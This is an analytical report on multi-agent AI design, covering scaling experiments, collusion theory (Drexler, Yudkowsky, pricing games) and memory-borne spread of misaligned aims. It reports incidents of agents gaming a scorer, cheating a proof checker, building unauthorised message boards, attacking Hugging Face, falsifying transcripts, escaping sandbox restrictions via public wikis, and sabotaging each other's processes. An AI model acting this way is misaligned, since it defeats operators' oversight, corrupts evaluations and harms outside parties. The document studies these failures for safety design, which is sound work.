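Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much the arrangement of agents affects results. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, five designs and six sets of tasks. In the Independent design, agents work without contact and a final step joins their outputs. In the Centralized design, an orchestrator directs them over several rounds. In the Decentralized design, every agent can talk to every other. The Hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents.

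| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

(The changes are relative to the single agent's score.)

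The average change across all the tests was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and didn't get far enough with any of them. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The orchestrator assigned the crafting to one agent and added only messages by having a second research the recipe and a third check an inventory that all of them could already see.

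The Independent design came last in all five rows, but this isn't a fair test of isolation. Its final step collects the answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so wrong answers remain alongside right ones. The researchers did this deliberately to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of correcting errors. Subagents under an orchestrator also have no direct contact with one another, and that design produced the largest gain in the table. On the sixth set of tasks, however, which involved operating a computer by typed commands, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, while orchestrated ones did 19.2% worse.

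Kim and colleagues report that Independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4%, so the Independent agents' failure rate was about 1.2 times as high, not 17 times. The amplification measure also didn't predict performance once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

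They also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, presumably because there is less to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. The command-line tasks are an exception to this rule of thumb, since single agents scored only 34.4% there and an orchestrator still made results worse. The full statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back. Some differences are also tiny. The 3.1% loss on software repair amounts to two or three tasks out of 160.

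All designs had the same limit on total steps, but not on tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that the multi-agent designs needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. If every design had used the same number of tokens, the multi-agent losses would look larger and the gain in finance smaller.

### Anthropic's swarms

The experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 used much larger groups. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, Anthropic ran isolated agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the isolated ones found 21 using 6.5 million.

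The connected agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but they could search anywhere, and roughly half of their finds were outside the core code to which Anthropic had directed the isolated agents. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the isolated agents found nine others that the much larger connected group missed. Where connection helped, it was because agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which agents that start fresh every time can't do.

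An agent that misses a flaw doesn't break any other agent's work. To test a project where the parts depend on one another, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups chose their own organisation, some had prescribed roles and some had a chief executive, but the choice of structure made little difference. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players couldn't make sense of the controls.

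The models' agents divided the work differently. Those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, and their changes often conflicted. In the groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few of them into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. They isolated themselves even though they had a forum and could have worked together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Their games were no good either, so merging is a poor measure of quality.

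Larger groups also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that as developers add agents to a web application project, the tokens used per agent fall until there are about eight agents and then rise. This finding does not show whether eight agents build a better application than one.

Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them that the others existed. The agents soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and began killing each other's processes and locking each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. One sentence in each brief about the other two agents might have prevented the misunderstanding, but not the conflict between their instructions.

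### Splitting the facts and nothing else

Most of these comparisons change the number of agents, and usually the number of tokens and the instructions too. The closest thing to a test of shared context alone is Anthropic's version of the "hidden profile", a task from research on human groups. Four agents must choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, but each agent also knows something the others don't, and together these private facts show that the other option is right. The agents talk and then vote. In the control condition, one agent gets all the facts and decides.

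Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. When the facts were divided among several agents, groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. Guessing would have given 50%. The agents were free to share what they knew, but they either kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree, as people do in the same task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with a smaller, openly available model and four options. Groups with divided evidence did worse than guessing, and worse than groups that received messages with the wrong content.

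Hidden-profile tasks are designed to mislead groups, so splitting the facts should do less harm on an ordinary task. But Anthropic's control shows that these models could solve the problem when all the facts were in one context, and suggests that letting subagents talk won't necessarily undo the harm of splitting the facts between them. An orchestrator that asked each agent to report all its facts might do better, provided the agents didn't omit the one that looked unimportant.

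### Which tasks gain

How much the parts of a task depend on each other is a better predictor of whether isolation will harm results than how difficult the task is. Kim and colleagues scored tasks for complexity from 0 to 1, giving financial analysis 0.41 and Minecraft planning 0.42. Using an orchestrator raised performance by 80.8% on financial analysis but halved it on Minecraft planning. One agent can read financial filings while another reads the news, but each move in Minecraft changes which moves are possible next.

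Parts can also depend on each other in a way that no worker would notice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which three agents each see the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of the results give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. An agent that reports only what seems relevant to the question would have no reason to report its toss. Brook's shortage in February was a fact of this kind, because it looked harmless in its own file and became decisive only when read with the other file.

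Whether isolated workers' errors survive depends on how easily their work can be checked. In the Towers of Hanoi, software could compare two moves exactly, so disagreement exposed most mistakes. Yan observes that the famous demonstrations of large agent teams, such as a web browser and a C compiler, share a simple test of success that most software lacks. A compiler, for example, can be tested on whether it compiles programs correctly. There was no such test for whether Anthropic's fantasy games were fun, and 80 agents did not produce a fun one.

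The volume of reading matters most when the other two conditions are favourable. If the material fits comfortably in one context window, the experiments at equal budgets give little reason to divide it, except to collect independent votes or a fresh review. If there is far more than one window can hold, a single agent has to skip or compress some of it, so both approaches lose information and the fair comparison is between those losses. The two suppliers' records fall in between. Counting late deliveries in 260,000 tokens of records suits isolated subagents, since the counts don't depend on each other and anyone can check them against the logs. Working out why the deliveries were late requires both files, or at least a dated list of interruptions from each.

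## How could isolation make scheming and collusion harder?

Isolation kept the orchestrator from connecting Brook's shortage with Arden's late deliveries. It can also keep a badly behaved subagent from getting the information it would need to do harm. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers or users did not intend. Collusion means that components cooperate against the purpose of the people who run the system. Memory and communication make both easier, but some schemes need less of either than one might expect.

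### What a long scheme needs

Suppose the manufacturer keeps both suppliers and asks its subagents every quarter how to divide the orders. Nobody knows that the subagents' model has acquired the aim of getting Arden more business. The subagents could move most of the orders to Arden over two years in steps too small to attract attention, but this would take eight reviews, each starting with fresh runs. The scheme would need a goal that recurs across runs, knowledge of the situation, a record of the plan and a way to coordinate.

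If a run picks up a goal from its context window, such as from a flattering email, the goal disappears when the job ends, although the next run may pick it up again from the same email. But every fresh run starts with any goal that training put into the weights.

To scheme, a run also has to understand its situation. Slightly misreporting a count of late deliveries is pointless unless the count affects the orders, and risky if somebody compares it with the logs. An isolated subagent told only to count late deliveries may not know whether the count affects orders or whether anyone will check it. But it can guess, because its training data included a lot about how companies choose suppliers, and the records may mention the next contract. A more capable model will probably guess more from the same brief.

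Without a record, later runs can expose the scheme. If the first quarter's run reports nine late deliveries when there were 11, a later run that doesn't know about the false figure may report the true total for the year. But statelessness removes only the first run's notes, so the false figure stays in the quarterly report, and a later run may take it as fact. Some plans need no record, since every run can work out for itself that it should settle doubtful cases in Arden's favour.

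Subagents have more trouble coordinating when they can't message each other. The one with Arden's file can undercount late deliveries, and the one with Brook's file can overcount them, but they can't agree on how much to distort the counts. They may still share a bias. If they share a folder, they may also use it as an unsanctioned channel, exchanging information in a way the designers meant to prevent.

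Statelessness between jobs doesn't prevent a scheme that fits into one job. A subagent that can run for hundreds of steps has time to delete a backup or leak a file before its context disappears, so the designer has to limit its tools.

### How memory can spread a bad aim

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes how a goal that is rare after training could become common through memory. In its example, a model sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a form people can't read, to make later runs care more about the issue. Over time, the concern might grow strong enough for the model to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

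A run whose only goal is to finish today's spreadsheet has no reason to influence later runs through memory, but a run with a long-term goal does. Redwood Research worries that memory will therefore favour long-term goals, many of which are dangerous.

Suppose that one run in 1,000 develops such an aim and that a company starts 200 runs a day. In a stateless system, about six of the 6,000 runs in a month will have the aim, and each will end without affecting the others. If all runs instead read and write one memory store, and any run with the aim leaves a note promoting it, the first note will appear after five days on average, and the chance that one appears within the month is over 99%. Every later run will read the note, and how many adopt the aim will depend on how persuasive it is.

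Testing before release may not catch this, because the dangerous state doesn't exist yet and so the model behaves well nearly every time. Testers could build a memory store as large as the real one, but they can't easily reproduce the months of writing and selection that would produce its contents.

Herd describes how a belief can change what a goal means in practice without replacing the goal, even if the agent never intends the change. For example, a child who wants to be kind might become a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. A model trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it stores that conclusion, later runs will apply the same values quite differently. Herd thinks an agent reflecting on its values over a long period might also make them more coherent and stable, which he calls "value crystallization".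 This could be good or bad, depending on which values prevail, so erasing the agent's memory to prevent the bad outcome also prevents the good one.

Redwood Research called the risk speculative in 2025 because nobody had seen a clear example. Das, Tay and colleagues have since produced one experimentally (*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave an agent a harmful or unwanted aim that it couldn't carry out in its own session. A second run then had ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, in a setting where it could carry out that aim. In the main condition, it received only the memory from the first run.

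With memory, the second run carried out the aim 71% of the time. When the researchers removed the memory tools, the figure fell to 11%. It was zero when the first agent had ordinary instructions. In the 11% of cases, the second run got the aim from files, which it had to find and open, whereas the software loaded the memory automatically. OpenAI's agents found a similar substitute for memory in July 2026, when they left notes for later runs in a package registry.

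A company can't use the 71% to estimate how likely this is to happen to its own agents, because Das and colleagues induced the aim with instructions and selected instructions that produced the behaviour. Their setup is also the one in which erasing memory should help most, because the second run had no bad aim of its own.

Das and colleagues also ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two runs. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the old aim remained about as effective as before. In another case, a session on a different task recorded a warning that the entry was malicious. The harmful action then stopped, so a shared memory can spread corrections as well as bad aims.

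Ordinary memories can affect agents' behavior too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's habits, such as impatience or a concern about cost, and then gave them tasks where those habits didn't apply. For instance, a user's taste for cheap flights shouldn't affect how many backups an agent orders for a hospital. Across eight models, these memories worsened the settings in the agents' tool calls at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. No agent was scheming, so this is better evidence for Herd's mechanism than for Redwood Research's.

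### When the aim is in the weights

Erasing memory can only return a system to the state training left it in. Statelessness therefore keeps the share of runs with a bad goal at its original level, whether that is one in 1,000 or all of them. Redwood Research suggests resetting a system whose memory has gone bad, on the assumption that the model wasn't seriously misaligned to begin with.

A model with a harmful goal in its weights can work out the same general plan in every run, but without memory it can't tell which figure it falsified last quarter or which file it altered. Its schemes therefore have to consist of steps that make sense without knowledge of the earlier ones. It could ignore a certain kind of fault every time it saw one, for example, but it couldn't spend six months winning an employee's trust unless each new run had access to the correspondence.

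Redwood Research also suggests that the two routes may be linked. Training may produce a model that schemes only in certain contexts, and memory could carry the aim from those contexts into others. If so, memory would be dangerous mainly when the weights already contained a flaw, and erasing the memory would stop the aim from spreading without removing the flaw.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

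Eric Drexler argues that designers can make collusion harder. He asks whether people could safely use systems far more intelligent than themselves, without trusting any one of them, by having them propose answers and criticise each other's. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to the common objection that the systems would collude by arguing that collusion is fragile, and lists five conditions that help it and five that disrupt it. A 2022 revision made communication a separate, sixth condition.

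| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | What limits on memory and information contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Few components | Many components | Nothing |
| Success with only some components taking part | Failure if one component defects | Nothing; this depends on how the system combines answers |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Different briefs, but not different weights |
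| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Isolation provides this directly |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others mostly can't observe | Statelessness makes decisions closer to one-off, and isolation hides them |
| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | Missing knowledge of strategically important facts | Isolation can withhold facts, as can the choice of training data |

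Memory is relevant to the fifth row. Drexler expected developers to use "fixed (hence memory-free)" systems for the practical reason that they give stable results. A system that doesn't remember earlier questions can't return a favour or punish a betrayal. He also expected developers to give each system only the information relevant to its task. Christiano's low-bandwidth oversight would be an extreme case of the narrow channels in the fourth row.

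Limits on memory and information thus contribute mainly to the last three rows. The first three need other measures, which Drexler relies on heavily. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes an organisation in which competing models propose plans and people choose among them with advice from other competing models. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plans, and separate systems monitor the work. Any critic can spoil a deception by reporting it. An orchestrator with three copies of the same model and no critics meets few of Drexler's conditions, even if each copy has a clean context window.

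Herd, by contrast, expects developers to add memory because it makes agents more useful, and Claude Code already lets them choose either.

### Why repeated dealings need a memory

Economists have worked out why one-off decisions disrupt collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round if both charge a high price and 6 if they compete. A seller who undercuts the other earns 15 for one round, after which the other retaliates and both earn 6 for good. Let δ be how much a seller values a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. Keeping the agreement pays if

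10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ ≥ 5/9. A sufficiently patient seller will therefore cooperate without any promise from the other. If there is only one round, the comparison is between 10 and 15, and undercutting pays. The same is true over many rounds if the other seller can neither see nor remember what happened, because the threat of retaliation is then empty.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using language models that set prices repeatedly and couldn't send messages. They instructed the models to maximise profits over a long or a short period.

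| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The row on unequal data comes closest to a test of isolation. The researchers gave sellers unequal access to competitors' past prices. This cut the excess by about two thirds, presumably because a seller who can't see a betrayal can't credibly threaten to punish it. The number of sellers had a less regular effect. Adding a third seller raised prices, although the models took longer to settle on them, and sustained collusion failed only with five sellers.

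The experiment also shows that collusion doesn't require messages if agents can observe each other's past actions. In an orchestrator-worker system, shared files and earlier reports can reveal those actions.

Messages still help agents collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five model sellers traded metal with five model buyers for 30 rounds, in ten sessions where the sellers could message each other and ten where they couldn't. The competitive price was $90. With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed above $90 and grew more alike. Without messages, asking prices weren't above $90 after the first ten rounds, although the sellers' reasoning still showed some inclination to cooperate. Messages didn't clearly increase profit, perhaps because buyers refused the higher prices. Total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613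 without, with overlapping margins of error. All the sellers had persistent memory, so the study doesn't test statelessness.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 games of *Liar's Bar* in which two players had adopted a secret channel. These two players exchanged 1,869 messages and used the channel to coordinate in every game. This supports Drexler's condition on communication, but it does not show what they would have done without the channel.

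### Yudkowsky's reply

In an online discussion of the 2022 version, Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that people are rash to think they can stop 20 entities much more intelligent than themselves from cooperating when all 20 would do better by it. The entities might find a strategy that nobody foresaw, or they might use a fairly simple one, in which each considers what the others could be like, estimates how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough. They could do this without messages or a shared past if they could predict how another system reasons, an ability that Yudkowsky thinks they would have and people would lack.

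Two systems would not need similar goals to collude. Suppose they want to use the world's resources in different ways, and people will shut both down if either reports the other. Each may prefer to collude for a 50% chance of getting what it wants than to have no chance at all. Yudkowsky agreed with a commenter who made this argument, and saw a clear reason for one system to betray the other only if their goals were exact opposites. Another participant objected that a system might ally with people against its rival, especially if it shared some of those people's values.

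Drexler didn't accept the reply as an argument against his proposal. He claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. Ruling out every arrangement would take something close to a theorem. He also questioned the picture of 20 "entities", arguing that a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without being a mind that wants things, and that a language model's basic training is in prediction. His 2019 report had already considered isolated systems that infer each other's existence. He argued that systems this perceptive would also infer the existence of different systems with adversarial roles, and would see that deception was risky.

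Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way. He could believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and testing defences, so that later systems would have less opportunity to cause harm.

Drexler's logic is right, but it can't establish whether a particular arrangement works, which a designer has to know. One researcher who finds his argument convincing thinks that preventing collusion takes careful design and a large group of systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion between just two systems in an unconstrained debate becomes nearly certain as they approach superintelligence. Today's common pairing of a writer and a reviewer also has only two participants, though the models are far weaker.

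Yudkowsky also objected that the systems have to think about deception and other minds to catch each other's deceptions. He would prefer a single system that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds, though he expected that to fail too. His objection is a problem for Drexler's sixth condition, because a critic needs to know something about how models deceive people to recognise a deception, and that knowledge could also help it take part in one.

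### Copies that need no messages

Cooperation without messages is easiest to imagine between copies of one model. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a reply to Drexler's general view of AI, points out that ChatGPT's copies are identical and don't persist independently. It suggests that such copies may be better understood as one agent than as a society of agents.

Suppose Arden's food-safety certificate has expired, and two copies of a model separately check the file. Either could report the fault, so hiding it requires both to stay silent. Each finds a note saying that Arden will lose the contract if the certificate isn't valid. If their shared weights incline them to favour Arden, each copy can conclude that it should not report the fault. Each can also predict, without sending a message or remembering an agreement, that the other will do the same, because both reason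 the same way from the same evidence.

The value of the second check depends on how closely the two decisions are related. If each copy stays silent with probability p, and the correlation between their decisions is ρ, then

P(both stay silent) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
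| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

The second copy cuts the failure rate to a tenth if the copies' decisions are unrelated, but adds nothing if they are perfectly correlated. The formula gives the same result whether the copies deliberately stay silent or misread the certificate in the same way, so a manager who sees only the two clean reports can't tell which happened.

Adding more copies may not help either. Suppose that in 5% of files a piece of evidence makes every copy stay silent, and that in the other files each copy independently has about a 5.3% chance of missing the fault. A single copy then fails 10% of the time, and two copies fail about 5.3% of the time. Ten copies still fail 5% of the time, because they all stay silent when a file contains that evidence.

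When a commenter raised the problem of copies, Drexler answered that a designer should sometimes treat several copies as one source of information. He also argued that limits on communication still matter, because they prevent coordination that depends on new shared knowledge. Two copies can both decide to ignore an expired certificate without communicating, but they can't easily agree on a false expiry date if neither knows which dates the other has seen. Without a shared clock, they will also struggle to act at the same moment.

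Even so, copies sometimes make the same arbitrary choice, as Anthropic's programming agents did with their branch names. That was harmless, but the same tendency could help copies choose the same file name or excuse without agreeing on it beforehand.

Using different models, as Drexler's third condition suggests, may not prevent collusion. Agrawal and colleagues found that mixing models from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't always make sellers less likely to collude. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a larger or smaller one, and prices still rose 21% above the competitive level, almost as much as with two equal models. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. When the other seller was a much simpler learning program that couldn't interpret the language model's pricing signals, the two never reached sustained collusion. A designer who relies on a second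 model therefore has to measure how often it fails to report the same faults as the first.

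## Does isolation hold when agents have reasons to break it?

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a security test, intending to isolate each one from the rest. About 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Models had colluded before in pricing games that researchers set up to study collusion, but these agents broke a separation that their operator was relying on.

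The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13.

### What the agents had in common

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, and an automated scorer checks whether it has succeeded. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give access to the string. They didn't intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance what a flaw allows.

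OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Agents stuck on different programs therefore shared the problem of how to pass without solving the task, and anything one agent learned about the scorer could help the rest. Within hours they had a shortcut to the secret strings, but they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent obtained its string. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings. The days of joint effort that followed, including the attack, did not improve their scores.

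The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted information about the scorer, while OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions. In an automated reading of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 showed both.

Scoring each agent only on its own task was not enough to keep OpenAI's agents isolated, and the agents' interest in their own scores doesn't fully explain why. Some had almost no budget left, so unlike the patient sellers in the pricing games, they had no later rounds to profit from. They still ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to give the others information. Many believed their own score was already lost, so they gave up little. But one agent agreed, under pressure from the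 others, to end its run with a very large budget unspent. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating spread from other training tasks, where it had taught agents to work in teams.

### The board as a common memory

All the agents installed software through one internal service, which lets users see each other's activity. On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the service to leave a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. Their messages were often too terse for an outsider to follow, but other agents usually understood them, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

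The board soon provided the agents with persistent memory, which their design had excluded. The software occasionally reset an agent's environment, returning the agent's own memory to an earlier point. Its posts on the board remained, and agents seem to have started backing up their notes there for this reason.

The board also let one agent continue another's work, giving the project a persistent memory that neither agent had on its own. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and with a much larger budget. It asked for the first agent's notes, and the first agent sent a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then skipped inspecting some code because its "predecessor" had already done it.

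The successor then became a coordinator and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients split their assignments and passed parts on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The sample also covers only agents connected with the board or the attack, not everything OpenAI launched.

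Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer, though, and its coordination was uneven. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as a memory for itself. Other agents then found the note and realised they could leave messages there too. So a shared store that lets an agent get around statelessness can also end its isolation.

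### Wiping the board

The agents had used a message board before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on May 12 an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. They did this using the access OpenAI had given them, without needing a security flaw. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using an improvised board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

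On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI removed the access they had misused, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. Testing resumed on July 7. By the evening of July 8 the agents had set up two new boards by other means, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first.

Erasing the messages did not change the model. The research model behind most of the attack was being trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the model. If training rewarded agents for using a board, the habit was in the weights, and erasing the messages would not have removed it. OpenAI attributes the habit to team tasks, which would also put it in the weights.

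OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' private reasoning. Nobody could read all this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often in nested trees of subagents.

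These assistants were unreliable. One overlooked a large part of the data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the assistants. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about what its own copies did.

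The records are also incomplete and partly falsified. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the board's records don't include those exchanges. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but investigators might not have recognised a better forgery.

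OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the boards in May, and could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since they come from the board and the investigators could trace most messages to a run. Explanations of why agents acted as they did depend more on the unreliable assistants. The investigation also provides little information about the agents that never found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then 1,200 is at most 6% of them. The rest may have stayed isolated because their tasks were solvable, their budgets were smaller or they behaved better, and knowing which would help a designer.

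### What OpenAI changed

In its August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Besides the unauthorised communication, it blamed three patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to obtain a reward, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, and adopting goals from one another. It locked away the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. It also said it was building more isolated environments, restricting internet access further, and using much more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning. The plan in OpenAI's technical report includes regular automated security testing.

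The report also argues that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The company had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. Wijk and colleagues agree that one of these, a filter for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the first board began with an innocent note, and a filter that recognises an attack on another company may not react to something as innocent as two agents exchanging notes about a spreadsheet.

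### A wiki that nobody was using

A second case became public in September 2026, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been posting on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts over six weeks, under 3,700 names.

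OpenAI apparently gave the agents a task that involved looking things up on the web, and intended them to read pages but not write to them. *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, quotes the researchers' finding that the agents used this read access to write. They asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it.

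The posts alone couldn't prove who wrote them, but OpenAI later acknowledged the episode, admitted that it had not disclosed it, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Reuters then reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher set up in 2008. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more such sites.

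This evidence is weaker than the Hugging Face evidence. Outsiders could see the posts but not the reasoning behind them, and the 3,700 names may not represent 3,700 runs, since an agent can use several names. But the case rules out the reassuring explanation that the July incident came from a single badly chosen internal service. The agents here posted on a German wiki, which an engineer would not have included in a list of everything they shared inside OpenAI.

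### Agents that had permission to talk

Google DeepMind allowed 100 agents the kind of contact that OpenAI had tried to prevent. The agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to write proofs for 71 mathematical problems, some of which no mathematician had solved. They could post on a public forum, send private messages and read a library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating.

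According to Clark, the agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents could copy the method. 27 minutes later, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, which it had not been able to solve before, at about twice the honest rate.

Nine agents used the flaw readily, and five more did so after some hesitation, partly because the cheats were taking all the remaining problems. Another 24 refused and protested by warning others, reporting the flaw or stopping work. The episode was over too quickly for the other 62 to notice. The protests had no effect because nobody was reading the complaints channel at the time and the agents couldn't remove a false proof from the library. The critics Drexler describes would be equally powerless if nobody received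 their reports and acted on them.

| | OpenAI's security test | Public wiki | DeepMind's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator intended | No contact between agents | Reading the web but not writing to it | A forum, private messages and a shared library |
| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the board | Unknown; 3,700 names | 100 |
| What spread | Ways to fool the scorer, then access to Hugging Face | Answers and ways around restrictions | A flaw in the proof checker |
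| Agents that objected | Some, but over 90% of those already active on the board joined the attack | Unknown | 24 |

Clark suggests that if agents are so determined to communicate, developers should give them channels and monitor those. DeepMind's researchers also favour open channels that people can audit. Their study can't establish that this works better than isolation, because it had no comparison group of isolated agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes it as a case study. In an isolated group, only agents that discovered the flaw themselves would have known the method. The study also didn't test whether agents with an approved forum would refrain from building a secret one. The larger share of objectors may be due to the permitted channels, but the model, tasks and instructions also differed.

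### Testing what one run can pass to another

OpenAI had intended isolation in July, in the sense that it gave these agents no tool for messaging one another. Actual isolation is much stricter, because it requires that no run can observe anything another run has changed, except what the orchestrator passes on. A log, an error message or a public web page can break it, although people don't usually think of these as storage.

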